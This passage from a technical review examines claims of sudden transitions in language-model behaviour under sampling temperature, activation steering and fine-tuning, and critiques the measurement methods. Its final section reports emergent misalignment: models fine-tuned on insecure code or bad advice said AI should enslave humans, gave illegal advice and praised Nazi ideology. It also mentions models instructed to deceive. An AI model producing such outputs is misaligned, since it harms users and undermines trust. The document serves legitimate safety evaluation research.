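where Tc is the critical temperature. This formula does diverge at Tc, but extremely slowly. Moving ten times closer to Tc raises χ by only 26 percent, and it would be hard to tell such a curve from an ordinary rounded peak.

Varying the text length should show whether this is a phase transition, because a diverging susceptibility keeps growing at Tc as the system grows. Ruan and colleagues instead report that theirs converged as they lengthened the texts from 100 to 300 tokens, and they present this as a sign of reliability. If the height of the peak converged, that is evidence against a phase transition. But the exponent is so small that any growth might be too slow to notice over a threefold range. Ruan and colleagues conclude only that the behavior "closely resembles" a continuous phase transition, and say that it needs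 further study because text generation is not a system in equilibrium.

### Two peaks and a control without interactions

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) looks for transitions without choosing an order parameter. At each temperature, it calculates how well an ideal classifier could distinguish texts generated just below that temperature from texts generated just above it. A peak in this measure marks a temperature where the output changes quickly. The paper tests the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on one prompt, with 20,480 ten-token continuations at each temperature, and finds peaks near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. It describes the output as frozen below the first peak, sensible between the two and random above the second.

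They write that the upper peak, near 0.5, is "perhaps better described as a crossover" than as a phase transition in the strict sense, but they do not say this of the lower peak. They base their view of the upper peak on a control experiment, which found the same kind of transition in a simple language model that draws each word according to its overall frequency and ignores all the other words. Words that do not affect one another cannot produce a collective effect, so this sort of peak is not evidence of a phase transition.

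The softmax alone can produce an apparent phase transition. If two words have logits that differ by d, the model almost always samples the higher-logit word at very low temperatures. At very high temperatures, the two words are about equally likely, and raising the temperature further has little effect. Samples from neighboring temperatures are easiest to tell apart between these extremes, at about T = d/4, which is T = 0.5 when d = 2.

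The same calculation suggests an ordinary explanation for the lower peak, though Arnold and colleagues do not propose it. A near tie, with a gap of 0.08, would give a peak near T = 0.02. The leading word would be chosen 99.97 percent of the time at T = 0.01, but only 88 percent at T = 0.04. Near ties occur in different places in different texts, which is consistent with the researchers' finding that the effect of temperature depended strongly on the prompt. Many prompts had a transition around T = 1, one far below 1, or both.

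A poster with the same title, by Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues, adds a preliminary test of the effect of text length. It defines a text's energy as its negative log-probability at T = 1, and measures heat capacity, the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. As the texts got longer, the upper peak in heat capacity per token became sharper and moved towards T = 1. The frequency-only model could not produce this, because with independent words the heat capacity per word is the same at every length. The classifier's peak also sharpened, but this is weaker evidence because longer texts give a classifier more information even when the words are independent. The test covers only one prompt and the smallest Pythia model.

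### Power laws without a critical temperature

Claims of criticality often rest on power laws. As distance grows, correlations level off at a constant value in an ordered system and usually fall exponentially in a disordered one. At a critical point, they fall as a power of distance. Correlations in human writing also fall this way, but a model that writes like a human is not necessarily operating at a critical temperature.

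Kühn and Rosenow (2026) tested this inference in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, using artificial languages with a known structure. In their main example, one symbol at the top of a tree produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on for ten levels, giving a text of 1,024 tokens. They calculated the exact probability of each next token from the grammar, so the result does not depend on a trained network that could make errors. They then sampled from these probabilities at different temperatures and measured the mutual information between tokens, which is how much one token reveals about another.

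At every temperature tested, mutual information fell roughly as a power of distance, without leveling off at long distances or switching to exponential decay. The exponent rose smoothly with temperature. A simplified model with two symbols explains why. In this model, each branch of the tree between two tokens multiplies their correlation by a factor q below 1. Doubling the distance between the tokens in the text adds only about two branches, which multiplies the correlation by q². Mutual information goes roughly with the square of the correlation, so it is multiplied by q⁴. For q = 0.8, about 41 percent remains after each doubling. Because this factor is the same for every doubling, mutual information follows a power law at any temperature, and temperature changes only the factor.

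A power law is therefore not evidence of a critical temperature in text with this kind of hierarchy. Kühn and Rosenow stress that their result does not rule out transitions in real language models, whose structure is richer. At high temperatures, sampling noise also meant they could fit as few as three levels of the tree. The objection to power laws applies less to the GPT-2 evidence than to most, because that evidence relies on how τ changes with length as well as the shape of the decay. The artificial languages did not show the constant long-distance correlations that GPT-2 had at low temperatures, so hierarchy alone does not explain those correlations.

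Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, studied random grammars whose output crosses over from gibberish to structured text. They found a series of phase transitions when the number of hidden symbols goes to infinity while the temperature goes to zero. This temperature describes how random the grammar's rules are and is different from sampling temperature.

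The table summarizes how the claims about trained models fare on the two tests.

| Model | Quantity measured | Temperature | Sharpening with length | Diverging fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Integrated correlation of proper nouns | About 1 | Clearer contrast between high and low temperatures up to 512 words | Growth up to 512 words |
| Qwen2.5 | Energy | About 1.2 | Not tested | Not measured |
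| Qwen3 | Average token vector | About 1.4 | Not shown | Peak, but reported to converge with length |
| Pythia, lower peak | Distribution of outputs | About 0.02 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pythia, upper peak | Distribution of outputs | About 0.5 | Preliminary evidence | Not shown |

### What evaluators should report

Evaluators do not need to know whether any of these changes is strictly a phase transition. The practical risk is mistaking the effect of a temperature change for a change in the model. For example, if a high temperature turns answers into gibberish, a model may produce fewer harmful answers without being more likely to refuse.

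A report should give the number of samples per prompt and the temperature. Saying only "default settings" is not enough, because the three models in *Blink of an eye* have defaults of 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The report should preferably also give results at several temperatures, including the one users will encounter. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) tested models under greedy decoding and at T = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) covered the range from 0 to 2 on tests of six abilities.

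Sampling at several temperatures also helps identify the cause of a jump. If low-temperature decoding has sharpened a smooth shift between two options, the interval over which the score changes should widen in proportion to T. Low-temperature decoding does not explain a jump that is just as narrow at T = 1 as at T = 0.1.

When the outcome depends on a single token, evaluators can report the logit gap, from which readers can calculate the rate at any temperature. This does not work for whole responses, because temperature acts on every token in turn and many different texts can count as a refusal. In the earlier example with one complying phrase and three refusing ones, the compliance rate is 40 percent at T = 1 and 57 percent at T = 0.5, but calculating the second figure from the first requires knowing how the refusals were divided among the three phrases. Researchers therefore have to sample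 responses at each temperature they want to describe.

Studies should also report any rule that discards unlikely tokens, because such rules create jumps too. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level and drops the rest. With two options and a level of 90 percent, an option with a probability of 9 percent never appears, while one with a probability of 11 percent appears 11 percent of the time. A slow rise in the probability of a harmful answer would therefore look like a sudden jump from zero in how often that answer appears, even at T = 1.

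## Steering strength: thresholds, plateaus and breakdown

Steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, with one list per token. It acts earlier than sampling temperature, which affects how words are picked from the probabilities the model computes from those activations. Researchers use steering to make a model more honest or more cheerful, for example, without retraining it. The control variable is steering strength, or how much they change the activations.

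The usual recipe starts with two sets of texts, one that shows the desired trait and one that does not. Researchers run both sets through the model, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

While the model generates text, they replace each activation h at that layer with

h + a·v

where v is the steering vector and a is the steering strength. A very small a changes almost nothing, and a very large one produces gibberish. Claims about thresholds concern the range in between.

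### Why the curve should be S-shaped

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau work out mathematically how a simplified language model responds to steering in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). They assume that each concept has its own set of words, that a prompt contains words from only one concept, and that a word is more likely after a prompt from its own concept. They also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly and that its logits are a linear function of its activations. They acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words.

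Under these assumptions, steering adds a·M to each token's logit, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. M is the token's average log-probability after prompts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after prompts without it. If a token had probability p before steering, its new probability is proportional to

p · exp(a·M)

In a hypothetical example, a model with a three-word vocabulary gives "happy" a probability of 5 percent, "ecstatic" 0.1 percent and "the" 94.9 percent. The vector steers towards joy, and the words' values of M are 2, 3 and 0, respectively.

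| Strength a | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "the" | Both joy words | Log-odds of a joy word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 95% | 5% | −2.9 |
| 1 | 28% | 1.5% | 71% | 29% | −0.9 |
| 2 | 67% | 10% | 23% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 69% | 28% | 3% | 97% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 48% | 52% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.8 |

"Happy" becomes more likely at first and then gives way to "ecstatic". A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average M of all tokens. That average rises with steering strength and eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Taimeskhanov and his co-authors proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, while the combined probability of the target concept only rises, along an S-shaped curve. In the table, that combined probability goes from 5 to 97 percent in three steps, but its log-odds rise by 2.0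 to 2.4 at every step.

They also derived that, for small strengths, the model's average loss rises with a², so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. The rise is smooth, with no threshold below which steering leaves the loss unchanged. For very large strengths, they analyzed a standard transformer, which repeatedly rescales its activations to a fixed size. When a·v is much larger than h, almost nothing of h remains after rescaling, and the output depends only on the steering vector. The loss then levels off because the model no longer responds to the prompt.

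A curve can therefore flatten at high strength either because nearly all answers already show the trait or because the model has broken down.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, steering them towards 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The probabilities of most single tokens rose and fell as predicted. The loss was U-shaped around a steering strength of zero and flat at large strengths.

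The predicted S-curve fit whole concepts less well. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false" and report messier curves for harder concepts, such as lying, and for vectors added at early layers.

Some of the irregularities came from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise appeared because the judge wrongly counted answers containing words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt with counterexamples removed most of this rise. Sampling can also hide the beginning of the curve, because zero hits in 384 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 percent.

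### Questionnaires: even in log-odds, abrupt in probability

Yes/no questions avoid both problems because researchers can read the probability of each answer directly from the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses questionnaires that ask the model whether it would make a given statement. Each questionnaire has 1,000 statements and describes one persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half.

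The researchers varied two things at once: the steering strength a and the number N of questions in the prompt that already had the persona's answers filled in. They propose that the two effects add up:

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + k·a + g·N^c

Here b is the model's initial leaning, k and g measure how strongly it responds to steering and to examples, and c is below 1, so each additional example has less effect than the one before. The table uses hypothetical values of b = −6, k = 2, g = 2 and c = 0.5.

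| Examples N | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 (0.2%) | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) |
| 1 | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 4 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| 9 | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) |
| 16 | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) | 6 (99.8%) |

Each step to the right or down adds 2 to the log-odds, as each step up in size did for the seven models. Moving the strength from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 27 to 73 percent with nine examples in the prompt, but only from 0.1 to 0.7 percent with none.

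Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants for each model and persona, then predicted the results at strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged across five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to reach 50 percent at a given strength, and those predictions had correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 with the actual numbers for the three models, respectively.

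These fits strongly support the formula near the midpoint, but support it less well in the tails. The difference between 0.1 and 1 percent is 2.3 units of log-odds, but it barely changes a correlation between probabilities. Many of the measured probabilities were also close to 1, where many formulas would fit. A comparison in log-odds would be stricter. The fits also used averages over 100 random prompts, so they do not show that every prompt follows the same curve.

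The researchers' formula is continuous and has no special feature at a probability of 50 percent, where the log-odds cross zero. The probability therefore changes steeply but continuously, although the researchers describe the regions on either side of 50 percent as distinct phases. An individual answer would jump only under greedy decoding.

The formula holds only for a limited range of strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was close to linear between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that. At much larger strengths, the average probability of the persona's answer went to 50 percent, even with many examples in the prompt. This fits the prediction that strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt. A model that gives the same answer to every question agrees with the persona exactly half the time, because half of the matching answers are "Yes". The 50 percent at large strengths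 is therefore a sign of breakdown, although it looks the same on a graph as the 50 percent at the midpoint.

### A reported phase transition in an agent

Studies of longer tasks have made stronger claims. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The steering vectors came from probes, which are simple models trained to predict a trait from activations. Each condition covered 50 scenarios.

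Yap sorts the five traits into three types of response. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with steering strength until the model broke down. For persistence and caution about risk, steering suppressed questions to the user without replacing them with other actions. Only eagerness to use tools showed the third type, which Yap calls a phase transition.

| Strength | Questions to the user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no tool call |
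|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

Yap interprets the results as a temporary breakdown in formatting at steering strength 2, followed by a new stable mode at strength 3, in which 88 percent of the model's tool calls are web searches.

The figures support this only in part. Tool calls other than questions rose at every step, by factors of 2.4, 2.1 and 2.7, which is fairly even on a logarithmic scale. The share of runs without any tool call rose from 38 to 58 percent, then fell to 26 percent. The rise may be chance, since it is about twice the standard error for 50 runs per condition and is one of many comparisons in the study. The fall is larger and less likely to be chance. But a run without a tool call is not necessarily a formatting failure, since 38 percent of the unsteered runs had none. No strengths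 were tested between 2 and 3, so the data cannot show whether the change was sudden.

The published graph also distorts the result because it plots Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. As the strength goes from 2 to 3, the average number of calls almost triples, but d falls from 0.63 to 0.39 because the spread grows even faster. A spread that large is possible only if at least one run made dozens of calls, so the average of 4 may be a poor guide to a typical run. A histogram of calls per run would show whether most runs had entered a new mode or a few had got stuck searching.

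### Two kinds of response at one strength

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of two separate outcomes in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. A judge scored each first attempt from 0 to 100. The scores were bimodal, with most responses either on topic or completely derailed.

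For each vector, the researchers define the threshold as the strength at which first attempts score 30 on average. With bimodal scores, few responses are near 30. If on-topic responses scored 90 and derailed ones 0, an average of 30 would mean one response in three had stayed on topic.

Two clusters at one steering strength do not show that behavior jumps as the strength changes, because the share of derailed responses may grow gradually, as the share of successful training runs did in the addition experiments. Testing this would require plotting the share of derailed responses for a single vector at many closely spaced strengths.

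McKenzie and colleagues did test ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, mainly to study a different behavior, in which the model interrupts itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and starts again. They report that these restarts peaked at 2.7 percent of responses, in a narrow window just below the threshold. Each strength had about 226 responses, so the peak represents roughly six restarts. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the shape of the peak is uncertain.

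A peak like this could plausibly arise without any sharp threshold. The model has nothing to correct under weak steering and can no longer write a coherent correction under strong steering. If derailment becomes gradually more common and recovery gradually harder as steering gets stronger, restarts will be most frequent at intermediate strengths.

### Ceilings and horizontal shifts

Floors and ceilings cause a different problem when researchers compare two settings. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which use tools over several turns. Earlier work had summarized such comparisons as a ratio:

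ratio = change in behavior in the agent / change in behavior in chat

The ratio would be above 1 if the agent setting amplifies steering and below 1 if it weakens it. But neither change can grow much more once nearly all answers show the behavior, so the ratio depends on the steering strength.

Suppose the log-odds of a behavior at steering strength a are a − 6 in chat and a − 4 in an agent. The agent then needs 2 units less steering to reach any given rate.

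| Strength a | Rate in chat | Rate in agent | Ratio of changes from a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | – |
| 2 | 1.8% | 12% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 4.1 |
| 6 | 50% | 88% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 88% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 98% | 99.8% | 1.0 |

A researcher would report that the agent is more than six times as sensitive after testing only strength 2, but no difference after testing only strength 10. The horizontal distance between the curves is 2 throughout. One can measure it by finding the strength at which each curve is halfway between its lowest and highest levels, and subtracting one from the other.

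In Pinto's data, the ratio crossed 1 in all five cases where it could be compared with a reliable midpoint. From low to high strength, it fell from 10.1 to 0.8 for one Qwen2.5-7B vector and rose from 0.07 to 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. At one high strength each, the two models had almost the same ratio, 1.04 and 1.00, although Qwen's midpoint fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent and Llama's rose from 4.8 to 5.9. The Llama result is the only reliable increase in midpoint, and under a stricter rule for choosing strengths its confidence interval just includes zero.

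Raw shifts in the midpoint are not comparable between models, because steering strength is on a different scale in each. Gemma-3-12B's midpoint fell by 886, from 2,320 in chat to 1,434 as an agent, while Qwen's fell by 12.4. In both models, the agent midpoint was about 62 percent of the chat midpoint.

A ceiling can make the ratio useless. Suppose an agent already shows a behavior in 99 percent of unsteered runs. Steering can add at most 1 percentage point, so even a vector with a large effect on the log-odds will seem to do nothing. Researchers could still locate the midpoint by steering in the opposite direction until the rate falls well below 50 percent, unless the rate stays near the ceiling at every strength tested. This follows from arithmetic. Pinto looked in the data for a real case where the ratio failed but the midpoint could still be located, and found none.

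A single sideways shift is also only an approximation of the difference between two curves. It fitted the data better than a vertical stretch in all five cases, but in three of them the distance between the curves differed between low and high rates. A shift measured at the midpoint therefore does not give the exact strength needed for a rate of 1 percent, which may be the rate that matters for a dangerous behavior.

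### When the model breaks down

Fitting a curve beyond the point of breakdown can produce a false shift. For one OLMo-2-7B vector, the agent's rate rose to almost 100 percent at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43. Coherent answers had dropped to 23 percent at strength 30 and 1 percent at 43. The agent's rate first passed 50 percent at a lower strength than in chat, which points to a small shift downwards. But the fitting program treated the later fall as the main curve and put the midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat, which would have been a large shift upwards. Pinto excluded the case.

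Breakdown can also be mistaken for success. Yap's simplest measure of autonomy counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user a question. At strength 5, the autonomy vector left the model unable to make any tool calls, so all 50 runs counted as fully autonomous. The breakdown is visible in the number of tool calls other than questions to the user, which rose from 0.30 per run to 2.10 at strength 2 and fell to zero at strength 5.

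*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) scored trait, coherence and relevance separately for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The trait score typically rose at low strengths and fell at higher ones, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. A rise and fall like this can come from two smooth S-curves. Suppose that at steering strength a, the log-odds that a coherent answer shows the trait are a − 4, and the log-odds that an answer is coherent are 8 − a. The share of answers that are coherent and show the trait is then 12, 49, 78, 49 and 12 percent at strengths 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The share falls after strength 6 because the loss of coherent answers outweighs the further gain in the trait, not because the model enters a new mode.

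The strength at which steering breaks down depends on the vector as well as the model. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more example texts tolerated stronger steering. At strength 3, no run with Yap's deference vector produced any tool calls, while the autonomy vector still worked. The deference vector was nearly three times as long, so the two vectors did not disturb the activations equally at the same value of a. A threshold at "strength 3" therefore means little without the length of the vector and the typical size of the activations.

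Coherence scores do not capture all of the damage either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used steering to restore honesty in models instructed to deceive, accepting only settings that kept at least 90 percent of normal coherence. Adding a fixed vector to every token still lowered scores on three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. Performance also fell sharply with small changes in strength or layer.

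One of their alternatives builds a jump into the intervention. It leaves activations on the honest side of a boundary unchanged and moves all others to a fixed target well inside the honest region. If the boundary is 0 and the target is 5, an activation of 0.01 stays where it is, but one of −0.01 becomes 5. A tiny change in the prompt could then produce a large change inside the model. Their other method moves each activation by an amount proportional to its distance from the boundary, so −0.01 becomes about 0.01 and there is no jump.

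### What a dose-response study should plot

The most useful single graph would show, at each steering strength, the shares of answers that are coherent with the behavior, coherent without it, and incoherent. Counting incoherent answers separately keeps a breakdown from being mistaken for a change in behavior. A second graph should show the log-odds of the behavior. If the log-odds follow a straight line where the rate rises steeply, the steepness comes from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to rates. That curve does not explain a kink or step in the log-odds at closely spaced strengths. Short answers with known probabilities work best for this graph. For longer answers, researchers have to estimate the log-odds from samples, and the estimates become unreliable when nearly all the answers show the behavior or nearly all lack it.

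The tested strengths must cover the whole rise. Pinto required at least five strengths in both chat and agent settings, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint of the rise between them. Only one of 25 earlier pairs of curves met this rule. To look for a threshold, researchers should add strengths around the steepest part and plot each vector separately, because an average over vectors can hide a sharp change in any one of them. They should also report the distribution of scores at each strength alongside the average, because an average of 30 can come from a mixture of good answers and failures.

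Steering with random vectors of the same length helps separate the effect of the trait from the effect of disturbing the network. If random vectors change the behavior just as much, the result has little to do with the trait. Herbster and colleagues also check text quality without a judge, by measuring the loss that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. A high loss means that the text has become unnatural, but repetitive text can have a low loss because it is easy to predict, so a study should measure repetition as well.

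## Emergent misalignment: sudden change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, unlike steering, which affects a model only while someone applies it. In early 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and some later work described its onset as sudden.

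### From insecure code to harmful advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. In reply to harmless questions, it also said that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

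Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the change depends on the intent the examples imply. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has similar effects, as does training on number sequences written by a model told to be evil.

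"Emergent" here refers to how unexpectedly far the behavior spreads. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that surveyed experts failed to predict the result. That makes the effect unpredictable, but does not show that it arrives suddenly.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the onset of emergent misalignment as a "snap" in the model's behavior and credits Turner and colleagues with identifying a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. The paper tests how robust these changes are.

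### How a cutoff hides the early change

Most studies use the scoring method from the original experiment. A judge rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. The answer counts as misaligned if its alignment rating is below 30 and its coherence rating is above 50, so gibberish does not count.

Suppose that all answers are coherent, that their alignment ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and that training lowers the average rating evenly from 80 to 20. The table shows the share of answers that count as misaligned under the usual cutoff and two others.

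| Average alignment rating | Cutoff 20 | Cutoff 30 | Cutoff 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |
| 45 | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| 30 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 50% | 75% | 91% |

With the usual cutoff, the misalignment rate rises by only 2 percentage points during the first 20-point fall in the average, but by 34 during the 15-point fall from 45 to 30. The curve therefore starts nearly flat even though the answers are already getting worse.

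However, the cutoff alone does not turn a steady decline in ratings into a sudden jump in the rate. In this example, the rate rises from 2 to 75 percent over two-thirds of the decline. It would rise much faster only if the ratings fell quickly or were less spread out. With a standard deviation of 5, the rate would rise from 2 to 98 percent as the average fell from 40 to 20.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the judge used only about ten different values, so the ratings did not follow a smooth bell curve and the misalignment rate mostly depended on how often the judge gave one particular number. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data using two cutoffs. The misalignment rate was 26.9 percent if a rating of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.0 percent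 if it did, so about 15 percent of the answers must have scored exactly 30.

They removed this problem by averaging all the ratings the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. For instance, if the judge gives 20 and 40 equal probability, the weighted rating is 30. Weighted ratings rarely fall exactly on the boundary, and with them the misalignment rate was 32.7 percent under both rules.

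The measured misalignment rate also depends on the judge. Gupta and his co-authors fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. Switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the misalignment rate for the same answers from 3.7 to 8.0 percent. A small rise during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused it. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model on ordinary data, read its answers by hand, and concluded that the usual method overestimates emergent misalignment.

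Cutoffs can affect the size of a result more than its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cutoffs from 20 to 40 to existing ratings. At every cutoff, the training it studied changed misalignment in the same direction in at least 96 percent of 75 matched runs. But the average reduction in misalignment grew from 1.6 percentage points at a cutoff of 20 to 6.7 at a cutoff of 40.

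### Four hundred answers to eight questions

Rao's team measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight questions. The 400 answers give a resolution of 0.25 percentage points, but they are not independent. A model that answers a question badly once is likely to do so again when asked the same question, and we can infer little from that about how it would answer a different one.

A standard formula estimates how many independent answers such a sample is worth:

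effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.2, the 400 answers give about as much information as 37 independent ones. At a misalignment rate of 20 percent, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points instead of 2. Even an unlimited number of samples from the same eight questions would give only as much information as 40 independent answers.

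The choice of questions matters most when researchers want to generalize to other questions. Nadaf reports that in the original GPT-4o experiment, 20 percent of answers to the eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 percent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance were. He therefore treats each question as one observation, no matter how many answers he samples for it.

Comparing checkpoints on the same eight questions is more reliable, because differences between the questions partly cancel. But the average misalignment rate can still move in steps. If the model's answers to one question change from always aligned to always misaligned, the rate jumps by 12.5 percentage points. Using several hundred questions would make these steps much smaller.

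### Realignment after forty examples

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases, either bad, then good, then bad again, or the reverse. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original model unchanged. One version used a minimal adapter in one place, and the other used larger adapters throughout the network.

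Misalignment rose sharply as soon as training on bad advice began, and fell steeply within 40 examples of the switch to good advice. In the minimal version, the model then stayed aligned even during further training on bad advice, so the recovery looked sudden and lasting.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so Rao and colleagues shortened them to a similar length, trying to keep their meaning, and repeated the experiment. According to the paper's summary, the rapid realignment then largely disappeared. In the results section, they emphasize a different change: bad advice could now misalign the realigned model again. Both results show that some of the original pattern came from the length of the answers and not from the quality of the advice.

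Longer answers could make realignment look faster because each example contains more training text. Forty answers of 400 tokens contain 16,000 tokens, while forty answers of 100 tokens contain 4,000, and a graph that counts examples does not show this difference. Longer training answers may also teach the model to write longer answers, which the judge might rate differently. Rao's team did not separate these explanations and reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

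*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned a misaligned Qwen model on good data, combining 12 kinds of original misalignment with 12 kinds of realignment. Misalignment was low afterwards in most cases, and two other models gave similar results. The length of the answers casts doubt on how fast and how permanent the recovery was in Rao's experiment, but not on whether good data can reduce misalignment.

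### Looking for a turn in the parameters

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the transition. If v(t) is the list of an adapter's parameters at step t, they calculated

turn(t) = cosine similarity of v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

This measure is −1 if the parameters keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. A sharp turn when misalignment appears would suggest that training had reached a new solution.

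In the first bad phase, the measure spiked at step 200, but the spike did not match the rise in misalignment. Later phases had many peaks and dips whether the model was getting better or worse. The comparison is flawed, however, because Rao and his co-authors compare a spike from the minimal adapter with a misalignment curve from the version with larger adapters. They report similarly irregular patterns in both versions, so the measure is still probably a poor guide to behavior.

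Other internal measures do better. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked activations along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They tested four models every ten steps, with three seeds. They used four datasets to build a monitor that relates these activations to misalignment. On three other datasets, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of checkpoints with a misalignment rate above 6 percent and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the rest.

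The total amount of internal change was not enough to identify misalignment, because harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations. Two Llama runs changed by almost the same amount along the main direction, but their misalignment rates were 4 and 29 percent. Combining all seven directions distinguished such cases. An internal measure can therefore track misalignment without showing that it begins abruptly.

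### Misalignment follows the training loss

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with how well each model had learned its training data. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on data that included insecure code and bad advice, and averaged the judge's ratings without a cutoff. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the training loss. Exceptions included Phi-4 on financial advice, where the loss fell quickly and then leveled off.

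A relationship like this can look sudden when plotted against training steps, because loss usually falls fastest at the beginning. Suppose the average rating drops by 20 points every time the loss halves. If the loss falls from 2 to 1 in the first 20 steps and from 1 to 0.5 in the next 280, half of the rating's decline happens in the first 20 of 300 steps. The same decline is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. Zhang's graphs use final losses, so they show that models that learned more of the bad data were more misaligned, but they don't show how misalignment changed during a single run.

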